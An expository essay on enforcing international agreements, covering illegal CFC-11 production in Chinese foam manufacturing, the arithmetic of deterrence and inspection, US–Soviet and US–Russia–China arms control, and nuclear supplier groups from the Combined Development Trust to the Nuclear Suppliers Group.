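A station downwind measures a region's total emissions, so it can detect emissions from a thousand workshops as easily as the same amount from one large factory, but it can't identify the firms responsible. Detection can also be slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the first public report came five years later.

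### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The treaty's technical advisers, TEAP (2019), concluded that the new CFC-11 had probably gone into rigid polyurethane foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. Many manufacturers legally used HCFC-141b as the blowing agent, which fills the foam with bubbles, but from 2013 the treaty began to phase that out too. As it became scarcer and more expensive, breaking the earlier ban on CFC-11 became more profitable. Manufacturers could return to CFC-11 with only slight changes to their recipes. One company representative quoted in Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* put the saving at 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne.

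TEAP estimated that hidden factories would have needed to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to explain the extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions. Production would have exceeded emissions because at least 3,000 tonnes stay in the foam for every 1,000 that escape during manufacture. At that ratio, the emissions imply at least 52,000 tonnes of production. The Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* puts undisclosed production between 2007 and 2019 at a total of 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. For comparison, legal world production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year.

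A very small plant with carbon tetrachloride and minimal equipment can make low-grade CFC-11 that is good enough for foam. But TEAP doubted that small workshops could have made such large quantities by themselves. Some large plants that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 could have been adapted to make CFC-11, although TEAP thought this unlikely because officials monitored them. Nobody knows how many producers there were, and a few larger ones may have made much of the supply.

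CFC-11 had many potential users. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) describes a rigid foam industry of about 3,500 small and medium-sized firms. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that China had consolidated its legal production of ozone-depleting substances into about 50 companies, which had quotas and frequent inspections. Policing the foam industry as strictly would have cost far more. Foam makers often bought their blowing agent already mixed with other ingredients, so an inspector had to test the mixture to find CFC-11.

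### Undercover callers and official inspectors

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, first looked for sellers, some of whom advertised CFC-11 online. Its undercover investigators then contacted suppliers of ready-mixed foam ingredients. Of the 21 that answered, 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It*, published in July 2018, called the use of CFC-11 "widespread and pervasive".

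From August to October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in materials from ten. They tested products from only 394 of the 1,172, according to China's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). A second campaign in 2019 focused on 11 provinces.

| Search | Firms reached | Firms with signs of CFC-11 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
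| EIA, 2018 | 21 answered | 18 admitted using it | 86% |
| Officials, August–October 2018 | 1,172 visited, 394 tested | 10 | 0.9% of visits, 2.5% of tests |
| Officials, June–August 2019 | 656 visited, 322 tested | 37, awaiting laboratory tests | 5.6% of visits, 11.5% of tests |

None of these groups was a random sample. EIA's sample may have favoured firms willing to discuss an illegal product, and someone selling CFC-11 has a reason to say that everyone uses it. The inspectors arrived after EIA had published its report, so firms had time to remove the evidence. One company representative told EIA that local officials called before inspections and told the factory to shut down, and another firm kept drums of the legal chemical "just for show".

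Officials also checked 19 firms after EIA's report. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, they found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. EIA later sent foam samples from companies it had investigated to an independent laboratory, which confirmed that they contained CFC-11. Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, reports that an industry association argued significant use of CFC-11 was impossible because sales of legal blowing agents matched foam output. The measurements at Gosan and Hateruma make that claim hard to believe.

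Judging roughly from the production estimates, the share of foam firms using CFC-11 during the peak years was probably much closer to EIA's 86 per cent than to the 0.9 per cent found in the 2018 inspections. If 0.9 per cent of the 3,500 firms had used all the hidden CFC-11, about 30 firms would have needed 1,300 to 2,300 tonnes each per year, which is implausible for small companies. If 86 per cent had used it, each would have needed 13 to 23 tonnes. But some firms may have stopped using it by the time of the inspections.

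Seizures were also tiny. In July 2018, officials raided two illegal factories and found 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, about 0.2 per cent of the yearly increase in emissions and less than 0.1 per cent of a year's hidden production. Officials could find only the stock present that day, so the factories may have made far more. But even at 30 tonnes a week, a factory would produce only about 1,560 tonnes a year, so supplying 40,000 tonnes would take at least 26 such factories.

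### The arithmetic of deterrence

A firm that cares only about money will cheat if its gain is larger than the penalty it expects. If i is the chance of an inspection during the year, d the chance that an inspection detects the cheating, F the penalty and G the year's gain, the firm is deterred when

i × d × F > G.

If the number of inspections is fixed, i falls as the number of sites grows. If there are only a few sites, inspectors may visit each one several times. The chance that at least one of v visits succeeds, 1 − (1 − d)^v, then replaces i × d.

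Suppose a government can make 350 visits a year, and a visit detects cheating 20 per cent of the time if it is a surprise and 2 per cent of the time if local officials often give warnings. The table compares 3,500 foam firms, 50 legal producers and the 16 Chinese companies that make carbon tetrachloride.

| Sites | Visits per site | Chance of being caught, surprise visits | Penalty needed | Chance of being caught, frequent warnings | Penalty needed |
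|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 | 99% | 1.0 times the gain | 36% | 2.8 times the gain |
| 50 | 7 | 79% | 1.3 times | 13% | 7.6 times |
| 3,500 | 0.1 | 2% | 50 times | 0.2% | 500 times |

A foam firm that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year would save about 100,000 yuan annually. With surprise visits, deterring the firm would take a penalty of 5 million yuan. According to Cooling Post, the maximum fine was 1 million yuan. After the 2018 campaign, officials fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 each, or little more than twice the assumed yearly saving. Firms also risked losing their materials, and the operators of illegal CFC-11 factories faced arrest, so fines alone understate the penalty.

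Raising fines has limits when firms are small, because a workshop that owes fifty times its illegal profit may close instead of paying. A large producer would gain more from cheating, so its fine would have to be larger in yuan, but it also has a valuable factory and a licence to lose. The table assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. If the same official warns a factory before every inspection, inspectors may find nothing even in 22 visits.

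China tried to increase all three terms. It gave provinces portable detectors, built testing laboratories and, according to Yang, substantially increased penalties in 2024. Ten HCFC-22 manufacturers set up a hotline and a reward fund for information about illegal production, sales or use. The rewards ranged from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, so an employee could earn more by reporting a firm than the firm saved in a year.

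### Moving control upstream

The illegal factories were easy to hide. One of the two raided in July 2018 stood behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province, and the other was in an unused part of a machinery plant in Henan. In May 2019, officials found a third, also in Henan, inside an idle resin workshop. But all three had stocks of carbon tetrachloride, totalling 248 tonnes, and this chemical was much harder to make in secret.

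Carbon tetrachloride is an unavoidable by-product of making two common industrial chemicals, dichloromethane and chloroform, so China can't simply ban it. But UNEP's document lists only 16 companies that produced it this way. From June 2019, the environment ministry sent teams to supervise all 16 continuously, replacing the teams every two weeks. It also required the companies to install meters. Seven had done so by the end of September, and the ministry planned to cover the rest by 2020.

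Inspectors can then compare the amount produced with the amounts stored, destroyed, sold or turned into other chemicals. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes, destroys 2,000, converts 7,000 and adds 500 to its stocks, it must account for the other 500. TEAP estimated that the hidden CFC-11 trade needed at least 45,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, an average of about 2,800 tonnes from each of the 16 companies. A company would find it difficult to hide a loss that large if its production were metered properly.

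Carbon tetrachloride is a chokepoint only while illegal CFC-11 producers can't get it elsewhere. TEAP found spare capacity to make it at other kinds of plants, mainly in the European Union, but no evidence of significant illegal trade. Controls on the 16 companies also depend on tracking legal sales, because a buyer could resell the chemical.

Upstream control began only in 2019, after emissions had dropped, so it can't explain most of the fall. Yang credits the nationwide inspections. But the Scientific Assessment Panel reports that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11, fell suddenly around 2016, and that its emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell around 2017. Both declines began before Montzka's team published its findings, so illegal production may already have been falling. The publicity and the crackdown probably still mattered, since global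 CFC-11 emissions stayed high until 2018 and then fell by about a quarter in one year.

### Other gases and missing stations

A similar problem has occurred with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of HCFC-22, even though HCFC-22 has few producers. China and India dominate its production. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare Spreads* cites an estimate that the world emitted 17,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2019, about eight times the 2,200 tonnes expected from countries' reports. IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, describes a later assessment that attributed part of the gap to China. The gap may come from unreported HCFC-22 production, or from known plants releasing HFC-23 they were supposed to destroy. An inspector could miss such releases without continuous measurements.

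Payments can also create the wrong incentive. Yang notes that under an earlier carbon-credit scheme, companies earned credits for burning HFC-23, and some produced more of it to burn.

Some emissions come from legal production, so closing illegal workshops would not reduce them. The treaty's limits do not cover ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock to make other products. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) repeats a 2022 finding that emissions of some CFCs used in this way were larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research indicating that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

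China planned to build its own monitoring stations from 2021 and start measurements in 2022, but in 2024 Yang still listed a robust national network among its unfinished tasks. That year, the treaty's parties approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations around the world. According to the environmental group NRDC, several regions had no stations. A producer driven out of Shandong could move to one of these regions, and scientists might see global emissions rise again without being able to tell where the gas was coming from.

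## Bargaining between two rivals: US–Soviet arms control and the problem of a third party

When a treaty has only two parties, a government that finds a forbidden missile knows whose it is, whereas the investigators who traced the new CFC-11 had thousands of firms to suspect. The government can also retaliate without hurting anyone who kept to the agreement, which Oye worried would be difficult in larger groups.

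Two parties also have only one relationship to settle. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs: three for three states, ten for five and 36 for the nine that now have nuclear weapons. One bargain can cover several pairs, but a limit that suits one pair can cause problems for another. Equality is also easier to define for two states, because each can have as many weapons as the other. If three states have equal arsenals, any two that combine against the third have twice as many weapons as it does.

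### Waltz's case for a world of two powers

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that two great powers are easier to manage than several. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argued that among several powers, governments are unsure who threatens whom and who will respond. German leaders before both world wars could hope that their opponents would not unite. With two powers, each watches the other and reacts promptly to anything it does.

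Each of the two rivals also depends less on its allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because its security depended on keeping its main ally. In 1956 the United States could oppose the British and French attack on Egypt without endangering itself. By the same reasoning, a power that can overrule its allies can negotiate about weapons without their consent.

Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation among several, since it would mean only "money for unnecessary arms" and perhaps some limited wars. This matters for arms control because Waltz was explaining how two powers avoid a major war, and someone could accept his whole argument and still expect them to build far more weapons than they need.

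Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued the opposite: more powers mean more stability, partly because each has less attention for any one rival. If a state with one rival builds 1,000 missiles, that rival will assume they are all meant for it, whereas each of four rivals might assume that only 250 are. This argument works better for armies stationed on a particular border than for long-range missiles, which their owner can re-aim, so each of the four rivals may count all 1,000.

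History can't settle the dispute, because the Cold War is the only long period in which two nuclear powers dominated the world, and fear of nuclear war may have kept the peace regardless of how many powers there were.

### What the US–Soviet treaties counted

In May 1972 the two governments signed their first limits on strategic arms, the long-range weapons each could use to strike the other's homeland. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Limiting these defences removes a reason to build missiles, because a side whose warheads can be shot down needs more of them to be sure of retaliating.

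The other agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union was allowed about 1,600 launchers on land and up to 950 on submarines, while the United States was allowed 1,054 and 710. Even with only two parties, the negotiators had to argue about what equality meant. The United States accepted lower numbers because it had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

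The United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. By the mid-1970s, 550 of the 1,054 American land-based missiles carried three warheads each, so the same number of launchers held 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles, and both arsenals of strategic warheads grew rapidly under the freeze on launchers.

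The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Such unequal cuts might have been hard to agree on if the two had been bargaining over a ratio, but a total ban left no ratio to negotiate. A total ban was also easier to check, because any such missile was a violation. For 13 years, inspectors could visit declared bases at short notice and kept a continuous watch outside one missile factory in each country.

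START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that number. Under these counting rules, the American total fell from about 10,500 warheads in 1990 to 5,900 in 2001, and the Soviet and then Russian total fell from about 10,300 to 5,500. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The treaty now needed five parties instead of two, and it didn't take effect until December 1994, after Ukraine had agreed to give up its weapons.

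| Treaty | Signatories | What it limited | How the parties checked | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections | 1923–1936 |
| ABM Treaty | 2 | Missile defences | Satellites | 1972–2002 |
| SALT I | 2 | Missile launchers | Satellites | 1972–1977 |
| INF Treaty | 2 | All missiles of certain ranges | Satellites, with inspections until 2001 | 1988–2019 |
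| START I | 2 | Missiles, bombers and their assigned warheads | Satellites, inspections and exchanged data | 1994–2009 |
| New START | 2 | Deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, inspections and exchanged data | 2011–2026 |

In a dispute over the ABM Treaty, it helped that there was only one possible culprit. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied that it was a violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States kept the treaty in force throughout, although Barrett's theory predicts that a two-party agreement could also have survived a period of punishment.

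The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026). They point out that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit current or recent treaties. None of the treaties above required anyone to dismantle a warhead. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. The treaties probably made cuts safer and harder to reverse, but much of the fall resulted from the end of the Cold War.

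### Two rivals without limits

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, four years after the United States, but the two countries didn't sign their first strategic limits until 1972. In that time the American arsenal grew from fewer than 200 warheads to a peak of more than 31,000 in 1967. The number of rivals stayed at two while the arsenals grew and later shrank, so it can't explain why limits came in 1972 instead of 1952.

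Several other things had changed by then. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. A freeze would have locked in American superiority, so Moscow had little reason to accept one. By 1970 it had caught up in land-based missiles. Satellites had also made it possible to count launchers without on-site inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. Both sides also faced the cost of missile defences that the other could defeat by adding warheads.

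Having only two rivals may still have helped. With six equal rivals, parity and satellite monitoring might not have been enough. But anyone who believed that a small number of actors was sufficient for agreement would have predicted one in the 1950s and been wrong for two decades.

### Five navies and one treaty

A group of five countries limited its main strategic weapon much faster. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships to keep up with one another. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping 66 ships, including some still under construction. Less than three months later, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy.

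The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Based on their shares of the total tonnage, the effective number of navies was 4.1. The five also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to build new battleships for ten years.

The ratio dealt with ten pairs of rivals by ranking the navies instead of making them equal. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. This bargain was possible because a fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases, so a smaller navy could still defend its home waters. Long-range missiles leave much less room for such a bargain.

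The Washington treaty stopped the race in battleships but limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so competition moved to cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to fix this. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, but France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement because France would not accept equality with Italy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

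More parties mean more governments that might leave. If each has a 3 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and one departure ends the treaty, a treaty between two has a 40 per cent chance of lasting 15 years and a treaty among five has a 10 per cent chance. More parties also mean more pairs that can quarrel, as France and Italy did. But Japan's departure had more to do with its ambitions in China and its navy's resentment of an inferior ratio, and it would probably have left a treaty with the United States alone. The Washington treaty also lasted nearly as long as START I.

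### Three states that each want to match the other two

Suppose three states have a, b and c weapons, and each wants at least as many as the other two combined:

a ≥ b + c,  b ≥ a + c,  c ≥ a + b.

Adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c). A total can't be at least twice itself unless it is zero, so only complete disarmament satisfies all three. Even if only two states insist on matching all their rivals combined, the third must have nothing, because adding the first two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c.

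More states can be satisfied at once if each wants less. If each of n states wants at least r times as many weapons as all the others combined, each needs a share of at least r/(1 + r) of the world total. The n shares can't add up to more than 1, so r can be no more than 1/(n − 1). Two states can each have as many weapons as the other, three can each have half as many as their rivals combined, and five can each have a quarter as many.

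To show what these ambitions would mean today, the table gives the latest estimates by Kristensen and colleagues of each state's military stockpile at the start of 2026. The figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of which deployed | Share of world stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 45.2% |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 38.0% |
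| China | 620 | 34 | 6.4% |
| France | 290 | 280 | 3.0% |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 2.3% |
| India | 190 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 0.9% |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 0.6% |

If the United States decided to match Russia's 4,400 warheads and China's 620 combined, it would need 5,020. If Russia then decided to match the United States and China combined, it would need 5,640, and the United States would have to respond with 6,260. Each response would add 620 warheads, and the race would never end even if China built nothing more. If the United States and Russia only wanted to match each other, they could stop at 4,400.

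On these figures, the effective number of nuclear states is 2.8, mostly because the United States and Russia hold 83 per cent of the warheads. A state with 6 per cent of the warheads can evidently complicate a negotiation far out of proportion to its share.

Third parties already complicated US–Soviet arms control during the Cold War. In the INF talks, the Soviet Union demanded for years that the limits take account of 162 British and French missiles, then dropped the demand in 1986. It could do so because Britain, France and China together had less than 2 per cent of the world's warheads. They now have almost 12 per cent, more because the two largest arsenals shrank than because the others grew. Deep cuts by two rivals therefore make it harder to limit the next agreement to those two. When the United States demanded that China be included, Russia asked for Britain and France as well, which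 would bring the negotiation back to five parties and ten pairs.

The arithmetic applies only if governments compare totals. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate needs enough warheads to survive an attack and reach their targets, and all three states could have enough at once. Suppose a state wants 30 warheads to arrive. If one in ten survives a first strike and defences stop half of those, it needs 600. If better defences stop four out of five, it needs 1,500. The number it needs depends more on how many of its warheads rivals can destroy or intercept than on how many warheads those rivals have.

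### Why China is building more

China's record fits the second standard better than the first. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that Beijing has always sized its force against whichever country it saw as its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building warheads and producing material for them once it judged that it could strike back at Soviet cities, even though both superpowers had far more warheads. After 2011 it came to see the United States as its main adversary, and feared that accurate American weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate.

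China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. It has built some 320 missile silos since 2020. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but expects its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller than theirs.

The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the Chinese stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads during 2025. It would have to grow by about 95 a year after that to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) consider the projection feasible but uncertain. They note that a 1984 American intelligence study wrongly predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. Even the Defense Department's earlier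 projection of 1,500 by 2035, which its recent reports omit, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

If Zhang is right, China's arsenal is growing partly because of American decisions. China never signed the ABM Treaty but benefited from its limits on American defences, much as a free rider would. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Zhang expects the eventual size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which defences and weapons the United States builds. American officials who think China is seeking parity would disagree, and China has made the question harder to settle by barely acknowledging its new silos.

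### How the last two treaties ended

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and its NATO allies eventually endorsed the charge. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the treaty no longer provided an easy way to settle the dispute.

American officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States while China, which wasn't a party, built large numbers of missiles in the banned range. China had been building them for many years while the United States stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the Russian violation was the more important cause. Once Russia was breaking the treaty, China's missiles made it more attractive for the United States to leave and build such missiles itself.

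New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In its last full declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it would expire in February 2026 unless they negotiated a new agreement.

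President Putin offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for disarmament, reports that President Trump rejected the offer and did not try to negotiate a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new kind of arms control that included China.

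The United States had reasons to refuse. Without inspections, it would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether Russia was complying. China's silos also create more targets. If American planners assigned two warheads to each of 320 silos, they would need 640, about two-fifths of the warheads New START allowed, and a limit designed with only Russia in mind might then look too low.

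But China did not force the treaty to expire when it did. It had less than 8 per cent as many usable warheads as the United States and Russia combined, and most of China's were in storage. China could not have caught up if the limits had lasted another year or two, and the United States could have dropped them later if China's arsenal had grown faster than expected. Russia was responsible for the loss of inspections and data, while the United States chose to give up the remaining limits. China's buildup gave Washington a reason for that choice, but the two largest powers could have made an agreement without China.

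### Talks in late 2026

In August, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow and Washington were not discussing a replacement. In late September, the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, but set out no steps towards limits. Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which may be a sign of flexibility or just an omission.

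Trump said the same day that China, when asked to stop building, had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. Such a cut would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, still almost three times as many as China but fewer than two-fifths of Russia's 4,400. Moving closer to China's total would therefore leave the United States far behind Russia, unless Russia made an even larger cut.

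## Supplier groups and new entrants: nuclear technology and armed drones

A tenth nuclear state would raise the number of possible pairs of rivals from 36 to 45. Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading partly through supplier groups, in which exporting states agree on what they will not sell and to whom.

A supplier group usually has a shared list of controlled items and a rule about which sales to refuse. Members also tell one another which requests they turn down, so that a buyer can't hide a refusal from the next member it asks. Each government applies the list through its own export licences, and no outside authority can punish a government that breaks the rule.

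Refusing costs a member the profit on the sale, and it achieves nothing if the buyer gets the same thing elsewhere. Let P be the profit, H the harm the seller would suffer if the buyer obtained the item, and q the chance that refusing actually stops the buyer. The seller gains by refusing if

q × H > P.

Suppose a supplier's profit from a sale (P) is 10 and the harm it would suffer if the buyer got the technology (H) is 50. For a sole supplier, the chance that refusing stops the buyer (q) is 1, so it gives up 10 to avoid a harm of 50. If other suppliers would fill nine such orders out of ten, q is 0.1 and refusing avoids an expected harm of only 5. When all the suppliers promise to refuse, q rises for each of them, so a government may keep to the rule willingly as long as it trusts the others. But q falls again for all of them if even one supplier outside the agreement is willing to sell.

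The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one to agree. If each supplier independently refuses 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them refuse is 70 per cent with seven suppliers and 9 per cent with 48. For 48 suppliers to reach 70 per cent, each would have to refuse more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Buying up the world's uranium

The first attempt to control nuclear supply began in June 1944, before anyone had exploded a nuclear bomb, when Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium and thorium ore outside their own territories. Canada sent representatives although it had not signed the agreement. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired the Trust. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.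 The richest ore was in the Belgian Congo, and papers published by the U.S. State Department include a Belgian contract to deliver ore containing about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of countries already producing it. Their hold on undeveloped deposits was weaker. The British Empire had 60 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon go into production, and Sweden had the other 40 per cent. The Trust's countries had only 35 per cent of the deposits that might be mined in ten years or more regardless of cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves warned that complete control was impossible.

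He also thought that Soviet ore would probably not be mined unless the Soviet government ignored the cost. It did ignore the cost. It used more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide captured in Germany, opened mines in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

Share of world output was the wrong thing to measure. Groves put the minimum working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons. If the world produces 4,000 tons a year, a rival that gets the remaining 3 per cent has 120 tons after one year, which is more than that minimum.

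The Trust's members also wanted the ore for themselves. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* describes a wartime decision to send all joint British and American supplies to the United States, which left Britain with no reserve. Britain then started its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. During the 1950s, prospectors found so much uranium in North America, Australia and elsewhere that ore was no longer scarce.

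The Trust had tried to control the supply of natural uranium, which was the wrong stage of production. A simple uranium bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. The hard part is separating the uranium-235 from the rest or, for a plutonium bomb, making plutonium in a reactor and extracting it from the used fuel. Later controls concentrated on the plants and equipment for these processes.

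### From seven suppliers to 48

In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. Canada sold India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. In May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to sell nuclear equipment only under international inspection, but France, a major supplier, had not joined. The Wilson Center reports that American officials also worried about growing competition to sell reactors. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger began secret talks, which led to a group of seven: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in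 the 1974 Initiative* points out that the founders came from both sides of the Cold War. Although the two superpowers were rivals, neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

With so few suppliers, governments could argue over individual sales. France had agreed to sell plants for extracting plutonium to South Korea and Pakistan. American pressure helped to stop the South Korean sale in 1976, and France abandoned the Pakistani sale in 1978. But West Germany went ahead with a deal to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

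The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq were uncovering a weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment from Western companies. In 1992 the group began controlling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. It also began requiring buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Nonproarchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023) puts the group's membership at 29 in June 1993, and Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* lists 48 members today.

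| Year | Members of the supplier group | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | None | 1 |
| 1964 | None | 5 |
| 1975 | 7 | 6, or 7 with India |
| 1993 | 29 | 8 |
| 2026 | 48 | 9 |

The 1993 figure leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which still had Soviet weapons on their territory. The growth in membership overstates the growth in key actors, because members such as Iceland and Malta don't sell reactors or enrichment plants. Admitting a country that does sell them leaves one fewer supplier outside the group, but also gives that country a veto. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, inviting a new member requires consensus.

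Despite the consensus rule, the group exempted India from its main condition of sale, the 1992 inspection rule, in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had objected but gave way. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, saying that an older agreement covered them. The consensus rule has been more effective at keeping countries out of the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India and Pakistan have both applied to join and failed because they are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

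The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, avoided the group's controls altogether. In the 1970s, Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and took designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts piecemeal from European companies. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts and dealers in Dubai shipped them, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. Governments had been counting supplier states, which did not account for a network that needed only a few willing firms.

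In October 2003, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Libya had bought designs and thousands of components but never had a working enrichment plant. A buyer that got past the controls could still fail to build one if it didn't have enough skilled engineers.

### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963, President Kennedy said that unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and at most seven in 1975. The number may have stayed low either because the efforts worked or because fewer states wanted the bomb than he feared.

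Statistical studies of nuclear assistance disagree about how much supply contributes to proliferation. Matthew Kroenig found in 2009 that states were more likely to build nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He found no such effect from ordinary civilian assistance. In the same year, Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that they raised the risk of proliferation, especially for countries that later faced military threats. Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because such programmes made them easier to catch and punish.

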